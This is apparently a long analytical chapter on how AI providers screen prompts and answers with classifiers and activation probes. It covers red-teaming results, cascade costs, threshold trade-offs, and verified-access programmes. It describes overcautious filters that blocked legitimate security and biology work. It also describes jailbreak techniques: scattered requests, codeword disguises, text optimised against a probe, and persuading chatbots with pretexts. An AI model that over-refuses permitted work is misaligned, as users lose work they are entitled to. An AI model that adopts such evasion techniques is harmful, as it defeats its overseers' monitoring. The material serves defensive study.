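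The second classifier read the answer as the model wrote it and, after each token, estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer. Classifying the full text would be easier, but the user would have to wait for the whole answer before seeing any of it.

Once the system has stopped an answer, it can't take the decision back, so the highest score so far matters more than the latest one. Training on the highest score alone can be unstable because the classifier then learns from only one token in each example. The researchers therefore moved gradually from one to the other:

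p(*t*) = (1 − ω) × s(*t*) + ω × max[s(1), …, s(*t*)]

Here s(*t*) is the classifier's score after token *t*, and p(*t*) is the prediction that training compares with the correct label. The weight ω starts at zero, so each token's own score counts at first. It rises to one by three-quarters of the way through training, after which only the highest score counts.

### Testing the first version

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively participated. They received ten forbidden questions and a description of the system's design. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that obtained answers to all ten. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unprotected model's answer. The researchers' mean estimate of the total time participants spent was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from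 3,242 to 7,417. The widely quoted figure of 3,000 hours is slightly below that interval.

None of the 113 reports that Anthropic assessed answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six questions. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A filter that blocked every prompt would have resisted the red-teamers even better, so the red-teaming result shows little about whether a usable product could resist them.

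The software developer Simon Willison criticised the goal of the contest. He argued that a technique that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks because someone without expertise needs many correct answers in a row to make a weapon. Their most successful red-teamer obtained fully detailed answers to six questions out of ten. If an attacker had a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be

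0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

This argument is strongest for a beginner who depends on the model throughout. An expert who is missing one step needs only one answer, so Willison's criticism still applies to attackers who already know most of what they need. In practice, the steps also aren't independent, since a jailbreak that works on one chemistry question may well work on the next.

The scores may also overstate what the red-teamers obtained. In many of the best reports, red-teamers had reworded a question until it looked innocent, or had obtained a very long answer that collected points through its length. An error in the software around the classifier made one report look at first like a universal jailbreak. The error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

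A comparison on a sample of the red-teamers' prompts gives an idea of what each part contributed:

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | About 16% |
| Safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and prompt classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the unprotected model rarely gave a useful harmful answer, probably because the red-teamers had changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers. The drop from 14% to 0.5% is still large.

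The researchers then built a more practical version from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a longer list of harmless categories and new thresholds. This version covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, which was not a statistically significant increase.

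The 3,000 hours of red-teaming and the 0.38% figure therefore apply to different systems, though the paper's abstract gives both. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader set of rules, the resulting classifiers had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%, several times the 0.38% figure.

A public test in February 2025 had less favourable results. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got answers to all eight, all in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had given participants an automatic grader that judged whether an answer was detailed enough, and had left the classifiers unchanged all week. A real attacker would have neither advantage but could take longer than a week.

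### Judging an answer together with its prompt

Cunningham and colleagues later found two kinds of attack that exploited the separation between the prompt and answer classifiers. In one, the attacker scatters a request through a long, otherwise innocent text, and the main model puts the pieces together. The prompt classifier may not flag any of the pieces. In the other, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, for instance by using everyday words for forbidden things. The answer classifier may then be unable to detect the forbidden content, because the meaning of the words is in the prompt.

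For example, a customer might ask the pharmacy's assistant to call prescriptions "recipes" and then ask for a neighbour's recipes. The answer would look harmless to anyone who had not read the prompt, but it would disclose the neighbour's medical records.

An exchange classifier takes both the prompt and the answer as input. It first scores the prompt alone, then rescores the conversation after each new batch of answer tokens. If the prompt defines a code, the classifier has that definition when the code appears in the answer. A scattered request also tends to become recognisable once the main model starts to reassemble it. The researchers' existing prompt classifiers worked well as exchange classifiers without special training.

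Red-teamers found four techniques that got the older system to answer all eight test questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by their own estimates. They found one such technique against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. The exchange classifier makes jailbreaks harder to find but doesn't rule them out, since a disguise that only the main model can interpret would presumably still work.

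The exchange classifier also took 50% more compute to run than the older pair, because it used a larger model for everything, while the older system used a small model to read answers.

### What a cascade costs

Most conversations are innocent, so running an expensive classifier on all of them wastes money. A cascade checks everything with a cheap classifier and sends only suspicious exchanges to a better one. Its cost is

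*C* = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ is the cost of the first check on all traffic, *c*₂ is what the second would cost on all traffic, and *f* is the share that reaches the second. In Anthropic's first cascade, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one and passed on about 10% of traffic. Setting *c*₂ to 1 gives

*C* = 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The cascade used 43% as much compute as running the better classifier on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that compute. Cunningham and colleagues report using 5.4 times less compute than the earlier exchange classifier. Their saving is larger because they also used newer models and more efficient software.

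Sending fewer exchanges to the second stage would hardly have helped. Even if *f* fell to zero, the cost would still be 0.33. The way to save much more is to make the first check cheaper, and an activation probe costs almost nothing. With *c*₁ close to zero and 5.5% of traffic going to the second stage,

*C* ≈ 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

This is about one-eighth of 0.43, which matches the eightfold saving that the researchers reported when they replaced the first classifier with a probe.

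False alarms in the first stage matter less than they would in a single filter, because they lead to a second check and not to a refusal. Missed attacks matter just as much, since the second stage never examines them. If the first stage flags 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade stops

0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 93%

The researchers therefore set the first threshold of the original cascade low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data. The first classifier may still miss an unfamiliar attack, and even an excellent second classifier can't make up for that.

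The first check can also look for a topic, which is simpler to detect than a jailbreak. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's system for biology first determines whether a conversation is about biology, then uses a classifier that needs more compute to judge the ones that are. Such a filter would send many ordinary biology questions to the second stage, but an attacker would have to disguise the whole subject to get past the first.

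### How an activation probe works

A probe is cheap because the main model has already done most of the work. To produce its answer, the model calculates thousands of activations for each token, and the probe combines these existing numbers into one score. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

p(*t*) = σ(W · ψ(*t*) + b)

ψ(*t*) is the list of activations at token *t*. W is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The probe learns W and b from labelled examples. The number inside the brackets, called a logit, can have any value, and the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts it into a probability. A logit of 0 gives a 50% probability of harm, a logit of 3 about 95%, and a logit of −4 about 2%.

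A probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A pharmacy that rents a hosted model can't build such a probe, because it can't read the model's activations. It has to screen the text, perhaps with a ready-made guard model, or rely on the provider's screening.

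#### Averaging over neighbouring tokens

A single word can produce a misleadingly high score in an innocent answer. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on the average logit of the latest 16 tokens:

z̄(*t*) = [z(*t*) + z(*t* − 1) + … + z(*t* − 15)] / 16

If one token has a logit of 10 and the 15 before it have −4, the average is about −3.1, well on the harmless side. Harmful instructions usually continue for many tokens, so the average rises and stays high. Averaging over too many tokens made the probe worse, presumably because short harmful passages then had less effect. In the deployed version, the researchers used a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the system has to store only one number between tokens.

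#### Letting a harmless opening count as harmless

The training labels created another difficulty because each label described a whole exchange. Suppose two answers start with the same paragraph of harmless chemistry, and only one goes on to give weapon instructions. Standard training would treat the shared paragraph as harmful in one example and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe towards giving that paragraph a 50% score.

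The researchers solved this by giving each token a weight that depends on its averaged logit:

w(*t*) = exp[z̄(*t*)/τ] / Σ exp[z̄(*s*)/τ]

Loss = Σ w(*t*) × ℓ[y, σ(z̄(*t*))]

The sums run over all scored positions in the exchange. The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and ℓ is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong prediction. A smaller τ puts more weight on the highest scores. The researchers set τ to 1.

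A harmful exchange might have only two scored positions, an innocent opening with a logit of −4 and a later passage with a logit of 3. With equal weights, the loss would be about 2.03, nearly all of it from scoring the opening as harmless. Under the formula, the opening gets a weight of about 0.1% and the loss falls to about 0.05, so correctly scoring the opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss.

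If the same two scores occurred in a harmless exchange, the logit of 3 would be a false alarm. It would get 99.9% of the weight, and the loss would be about 3.05. A loss this large makes sense in a product where one high score can cut off an answer.

Averaging and weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and using both lowered it most. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks when it read all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. It did better than the text classifier that used less compute in the first cascade, and almost as well as the other one. However, it flagged more harmless science questions, and the attackers who wrote the test prompts had not been trying to evade a probe.

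#### Combining the probe with a text classifier

The probe and the text classifiers tended to make different mistakes, so a combination of the two did better than either alone. In the final system, a probe scores every exchange on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the score passes a threshold, an exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores it too, and the system combines their logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

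If the probe gives a logit of 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25, so the classifier's score roughly cancels the probe's. If the classifier gives 1 instead, the result is 1.55.

An attacker who reaches the second stage must therefore keep the combined score down, and a trick aimed at one detector may not affect the other. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) tested this with prompt injections, using an attacker who could read the model's internal values. Text optimised against one probe reduced that probe's detection rate from 100% to 48%, while a separate text classifier's rate fell only from 62.5% to 60%. In Anthropic's design, the text classifier runs only on exchanges that the probe has flagged, so an attack that keeps the probe's score low avoids the combined check.

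### Results for four generations of the system

Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers attack the original design and its three successors. The researchers judged each answer by the same half-detail standard and counted a vulnerability as serious if one technique got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Model it protected | Serious vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries (95% range) | Relative computing cost | Production queries refused |
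|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 (10 to 32) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 (1 to 32) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 (3 to 21) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

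The clearest improvement is that the final system needed about one-fortieth as much computing as the exchange classifier alone. This result doesn't depend on the red-teamers' luck or skill.

The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but its own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the improvement is smaller than it first appears. The final system also refused slightly more queries than the two before it.

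The evidence on security is much weaker because the counts are small. The ranges in the table assume that every query has the same small, independent chance of revealing a vulnerability, and all four ranges overlap. If the oldest and newest systems were equally likely to reveal a vulnerability on each query, the newest would have at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time by chance. The result is some evidence of progress, but not enough to rule out luck.

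Even this calculation is generous, because queries aren't independent. A skilled red-teamer may send thousands of variations on one idea, and a beginner may send as many with no chance of success. The protected model also changed between campaigns. For the last two, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions and scoring guides, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. These changes probably made the red-teaming more effective, so the newer systems may have faced a harder test. They also make it hard to attribute any difference to the classifiers alone.

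The third system's results depended heavily on who was attacking it. No participant in the bounty programme found a technique that made it answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model would. But expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours.

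Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 in external tests with static attacks. They recommend that providers screen prompts, reasoning and answers, using the text or the model's activations, because one check may catch what another misses.

### Where probes for Gemini failed to generalise

Anthropic's results came mostly from weapons questions and ordinary chat. Google DeepMind ran into different problems when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained the probes mainly on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested them on other kinds of input that a real product receives. Some test prompts contained around 900,000 tokens of code, with a harmful request at the beginning, near the end or just before the last block.

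The table compares a simple linear probe, the improved probe that the researchers chose for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

| Type of error | Simple probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
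| Missed attacks that a model had rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Flagged short, harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Flagged very long, harmless prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The simple probe failed on long prompts because it averaged its scores over the whole text, so even an obviously harmful passage had almost no influence on the result. If 100 harmful tokens have a logit of 10 and the other 899,900 have −1, the average is still −0.999.

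Taking the highest score instead of the average solves that problem but causes false alarms on long prompts, because some harmless passage in a million tokens is likely to look suspicious. One probe of this kind flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The improved probe calculates a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and takes the highest of those averages, so a short harmful passage counts but a single odd token has less effect.

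Training on long prompts also helped. A probe trained this way missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, but the training cost 22 times as much. The better design gave most of the improvement when trained only on short examples.

The improved probe still missed about a quarter of attacks that unfold over several turns and more than two-fifths of those hidden in a story. Kramár and colleagues concluded that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on both kinds of attack but flagged more of the harmless security questions. Given these results, a probe that does well on one company's tests may not do well on another's traffic.

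The researchers also tried a cascade that, unlike Anthropic's, allows a prompt if the probe's score is low, blocks it if the score is high, and consults a language model only for scores in between. With about 8% of prompts going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the language model's cost. The error bars were wide, so the lower cost is better established than the gain in accuracy. Because the probe can block a prompt on its own, the language model can't correct the error when a harmless prompt gets a high score.

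Google used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini. The study covered only prompts, so it doesn't show how well such probes would classify an answer while the model is writing it.

### Probes that follow a long conversation

A coding agent can work for hours, and a harmful step may come long after a harmless start. Reflection AI, which develops the large model Beam, built a probe for this case. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the probe, which has a small memory that it updates at every token, so its score depends on earlier parts of the conversation as well as the current token.

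They also labelled their data more finely, using a language model to divide each conversation into separate requests, actions and explanations and to label each one in light of what came before. If a user makes a harmful request and the agent refuses, the request and the refusal get separate labels. The innocent opening gets its own label too, so this method deals with it more directly than Anthropic's weighting does. The method requires far more labelling, though, and they trained the probe on more than a million labelled pieces.

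The researchers set the thresholds so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. On new data, it detected 93.1% of harmful pieces and flagged 5.44% of harmless conversations. Kimi K3, a language model that read the text instead, detected 72.7% of the harmful pieces. The probe had specialised training and Kimi K3 had only instructions, so this result doesn't show that activations are generally more informative than text. On short, isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed.

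The probe also caught most of a set of attacks that had already succeeded against Beam, and the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But 16 of the 88 forbidden behaviours in the test still had at least one successful attack that the probe missed. This was also a static test for the probe, because the program that produced the attacks had received no feedback from it.

#### Running a probe in a live service

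A probe needs little computation, but in a live service its score also has to arrive in time. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes software for running probes, distinguishes two ways to run them. A probe that runs as part of generation can stop a request before the next token, but it may delay the answer. A probe that runs alongside generation doesn't delay it, because the system discards some of the probe's data if the probe falls behind.

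Alfano and colleagues held back each token until the probe had scored it. When the probe shared Beam's four graphics processors and 64 people used the model at once, output fell by 4.8%. The median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, a difference that few users would notice. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6% but required buying a fifth processor for every four. The cascade formula's near-zero figure for a probe is therefore a good estimate of the added arithmetic but underestimates the total overhead.

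Long sessions also give a probe many chances to raise a false alarm. In a separate test on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56%, while the three language models flagged at most 0.09% when they judged each session as a whole. A stricter threshold lowered the probe's rate to 0.09%, but it also reduced the share of harmful requests the probe caught from 78.7% to 67.6% on another set of 1,000.

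## Blocked legitimate requests and the choice of threshold

A company that runs a classifier also has to choose its threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more legitimate requests, as the two settings of Alfano and colleagues' probe showed.

Most flags are false even when a classifier is very accurate, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a product handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are real attempts to get a forbidden answer. A classifier that catches 95% of the attempts and wrongly flags 0.05% of everything else will raise

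0.95 × 100 + 0.0005 × 9,999,900 ≈ 5,095 flags

Only 95 of the flagged exchanges, or 1.9%, are real attacks. The classifier wrongly flags only one harmless exchange in 2,000, but there are about 100,000 harmless exchanges for every attack. A single flag is therefore weak evidence that a user attempted an attack.

The table adds a higher and a lower threshold to the example. The figures are invented, but real classifiers usually show the same diminishing returns.

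| Threshold | Real attempts caught | Harmless exchanges flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 of 100 | 500 | 13.8% |
| Middle | 95 of 100 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Low | 99 of 100 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one stops 15 more attempts and blocks 4,500 more legitimate requests, or 300 for each extra attempt stopped. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one stops only four more attempts and blocks another 11,250 legitimate requests for each.

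Whether that cost is acceptable depends on how much harm an attack does. Let p be the probability that a request is part of an attack, H the harm if the system lets an attack through, and B the cost of blocking a legitimate request. Blocking is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p > B / (B + H)

If an unlisted discount costs the pharmacy $10 and blocking an honest customer loses it $20, the assistant should block a request only when it is more than 67% likely to be an attempt to get an unlisted discount. If allowing an attack does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate request, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, and the system should block even a request that is 99.8% likely to be legitimate.

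In practice, nobody knows H for a biological weapon. The provider also chooses the threshold, but wrongly blocked users bear most of B.

### The safety margin for Fable 5

Anthropic's wide safety margin for Fable 5 makes sense if H is very large. In cybersecurity, the classifiers allowed only requests that looked, in Anthropic's words, "very clearly safe." The company also blocked most requests about biology and chemistry.

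Anthropic's earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. The company was no longer certain this was enough, partly because of a test on viruses used to deliver gene therapy. Its new models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the viruses' outer shells, a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

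Anthropic made the cyber filter stricter still at the end of June, when it was trying to get the government to lift its suspension of Fable 5. In over 99% of cases, a retrained classifier blocked the technique that Amazon's researchers had reported, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. By Anthropic's own account, the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, so the change added little protection while producing more false positives.

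### A weaker answer instead of a refusal

Blocked requests to Fable 5 fall back to an older model, which Anthropic described as "a far better experience than an outright refusal". The fallback reduces B, because users still get an answer when the system wrongly blocks a request. A smaller B justifies a lower threshold. The fallback helps less if the task needs the stronger model, or if the older model's filters also block the request.

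Anthropic's benchmark results give a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of coding tasks, *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1. On a set of scientific tasks, the gap between the 5.2 versions was only 0.7 percentage points, which *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Specialists whose work often triggers the classifiers lose more than these averages show.

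### Rates per session and rates per query

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues refused 0.05% of production queries. These rates differ by up to a factor of 100, but the same classifier could produce both, because a session can contain many queries and counts as affected if even one of them triggers a classifier. By the formula for repeated attempts, a classifier with a 0.05% chance of triggering on each query, independently of the others, would affect 4.9% of sessions that contain 100 queries.

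This doesn't mean that Fable 5's per-query rate was 0.05%. Triggers tend to cluster, since someone who asks one question about malware often asks many more, and sessions vary greatly in length. Fable 5's classifiers also cover more subjects than the earlier system, which was built for weapons questions. The 5% includes requests that the classifiers were right to block, so it isn't a false-positive rate either.

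An average over all traffic can also hide a large effect on a few customers. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate for a separate safeguard that, without telling the user, made Fable 5 less useful for developing competing models. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect roughly 30% of their traffic.

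### The August 2026 change to the biology filter

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and give healthcare professionals more support with clinical tasks. Before the change, in June, the pharmacy customer's question about a cold remedy might well have gone to the older model.

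Requests involving virology, toxicology, molecular design, professional biology research or drug development still went to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic said that without a broad filter at launch, it would have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it built a more precise filter. It kept the block on research because legitimate and dangerous work can look the same. For example, scientists who develop a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic argued that sophisticated attackers exploit this ambiguity.

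Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Raising the old classifier's threshold would also have let more harmless requests through, but more dangerous ones would have passed too. A classifier that better separates harmless and dangerous requests can reduce false positives without missing more attacks. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no rate of missed attacks before or after the change.

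The 85% figure also changed meaning between announcements. In August it referred to all biology-related fallbacks. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it described the same improvement as 85% fewer triggers on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. A researcher whose work the filter still covers would have noticed little difference under either description. *Access versus catastrophe* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the blocking had become a running joke, with one person quipping that Fable 5 still wouldn't explain how babies are made.

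Anthropic later reported about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. Part of that reduction came from a rule change that allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities. Requests for penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for flaws still went to an Opus model. According to the system card, Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

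### The cost to security teams

After OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team wanted to use language models to reconstruct the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading models through commercial interfaces, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which included real attack commands and exploit code. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines. The team finished the analysis in hours, though it says such work would usually take days, and no credentials from the log left the company.

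*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the blocked models as Claude Opus and Fable. If that is right, a fallback from Fable to Opus would not have solved the problem.

Other accounts describe worse damage than Hugging Face's own disclosure does. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that American guardrails "stymied its defense", and Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, says switching models delayed the response. The disclosure mentions no delay, though the failed attempts must have taken some time. The safeguards obstructed the log analysis but did not stop Hugging Face from detecting the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring.

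The same filters can also block routine security work. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes developers who asked Claude Code with Fable 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol to review their own software for weaknesses. Both refused, Codex after mapping out possible attacks. The developers finished the review with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

Bianco, who writes for Cisco Talos, calls this burden a "safety penalty" and argues that attackers avoid it. They can choose an open-weight model with fewer restrictions or remove the safety training from one, while most security teams depend on hosted models. Bianco thinks accepting the penalty was worthwhile when hosted models were far ahead, but open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning and the restrictions on hosted models have tightened.

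Soni and Singh reported for Reuters that providers face a problem because defensive work often looks like hacking and attackers have tricked models by posing as defenders. The attackers in Cisco Talos' logs invented such pretexts, which they would have had little reason to do if an unrestricted model had served them equally well. However, one of them switched to an uncensored model and lost little by being refused, so a block may only delay a determined attacker.

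The disagreement depends largely on what the best open-weight model can do. Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 in the Amazon case, so blocking that kind of work hinders defenders and barely slows an attacker. Blocking a task that no open-weight model can do protects defenders more. This is a reason to filter only a model's most advanced abilities, although a provider may not know which abilities those are when it releases the model. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* quotes someone at an AI security startup who preferred to start strict and relax the rules over time.

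The victims in the July case disagreed about its lesson. Hugging Face's disclosure says that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and recommends that defenders have a capable model ready on their own machines. The company's co-founder Clement Delangue went further, calling on X for all defenders to have more powerful models "without restrictions". SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* suggests testing hosted models on real malicious files before an incident. Bianco also advises security teams to track how often their models refuse.

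### Verified access

A provider can loosen the filters for users whose identity and work it has checked. If these users attack less often than the public, a flag on one of their requests is more likely to be a false alarm. In the example of 10 million exchanges, a flag had a 1.9% chance of marking a real attack. Among users who attempted attacks a tenth as often, the chance would be about 0.19%, so the provider could reasonably allow requests from them that it would block from unvetted users.

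Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
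| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only, up to 25 users | None; reviewed with the US government |

Individuals must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also protect their accounts, for instance by replacing access keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen key. Every tier still prohibits some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks.

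The kind of analysis that Hugging Face needed now falls within the lowest tier. But two days is a long time during a break-in, so a security team has to apply before it needs the access. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still run into blocks on permitted work. By default, approval covers only an organisation's own security work. A firm that serves clients needs a separate approval, which Anthropic does not yet give for products in which customers can prompt the model themselves.

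Biologists have had fewer options. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says Fable models will continue to block professional biology, even for researchers on Anthropic's plan for verified academic laboratories. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, offers Mythos models to vetted researchers. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a program for selected institutions and acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for beneficial research.

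Checking someone's credentials does not establish what they will do with the model. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that the company had blocked scientists whose use could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic's cyber programme therefore monitors its members as well as verifying them. Members must, with some exemptions, let the company retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

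## Business and legal rules in customer-facing applications

The classifiers that blocked Hugging Face's security team would not stop the pharmacy's assistant from giving a customer an unlisted discount, because providers build them to detect subjects such as weapons and malware. The only safeguard against an unlisted discount is often one line in the system prompt.

### Why an operator's rules are easier to break

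The instruction hierarchy does little to protect an operator's rule from a customer who doesn't openly challenge it. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot has been told not to give discounts, and a customer says her parcel came a week late and asks what the pharmacy can do about it. A generous human assistant might well offer a discount, and safety training hasn't taught the model to treat that as harmful.

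In *LLM guardrails*, a guide from the software-monitoring company Datadog, Sobolik and George recommend using the system prompt to warn the model about common attacks, such as requests to switch persona. They add that covering more attacks makes the prompt longer. Even with a longer prompt, the model still has to judge whether a particular message fits one of the descriptions.

Two early failures became famous mainly because they were funny. In December 2023, a visitor to a Californian Chevrolet dealer's website told its chatbot to agree with whatever customers said, and the chatbot then replied that it would sell an SUV for one dollar. It could not complete a sale, and the visitor did not get the car. In January 2024, a customer looking for a missing parcel got the delivery company DPD's British chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how bad the company was. DPD blamed a system update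 and switched off the AI part of the chatbot.

Rules of this kind can be weak even when they are the provider's own. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises a test in which NPR, the US public radio network, asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. NPR posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter. All five chatbots declined at first, but NPR got around most refusals by saying the user was short of time. After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates, though none gave one to the independent. By comparison, experts needed hours to get answers about weapons from the best-defended products.

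NPR's test was small, and the companies disputed what it meant. OpenAI objected that NPR had set out to elicit a particular response and that most voters don't use ChatGPT that way, but the same could be said of any jailbreak test. Anthropic said that Claude's lists were framed as responses to the criteria in the prompts. This objection is stronger, because a list of candidates who share a voter's stated views isn't clearly a recommendation. Rules against "recommending candidates" or giving investment advice leave the model to distinguish information from advice.

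### Safeguards that stay in the provider's own app

An operator can also overestimate how much protection comes with a provider's model. The provider's consumer app has its own system prompt and sometimes other safeguards, which don't necessarily apply when another company uses the same model through the API.

A Dewey Square Group study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that 13.9% of the answers seven chatbots gave about voting logistics in October 2026 were outdated or inaccurate. Claude's answers were wrong about one time in three. The researchers asked ordinary questions and were not attacking the chatbots. Anthropic responded that they had done part of the work through the developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's answers through that interface with its answers on the web and found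 them similar.

If Anthropic is right, a county that builds a voter-information chatbot on Claude could get fewer safeguards than the public gets on Claude.ai. If the nonprofit is right, the extra safeguards made little difference to how Claude answered these questions. Either way, the county would have to check the answers itself.

One known difference between Claude.ai and other companies' products built on Claude is the default instructions. Anthropic told NPR that it had recently updated Claude.ai's instructions to improve responses to requests for voting advice, but companies that build their own products have to write their own instructions. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that only about 0.01% of US conversations on Claude.ai included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Claude.ai is a general-purpose app, and a product built to answer questions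 about elections would probably receive such requests much more often.

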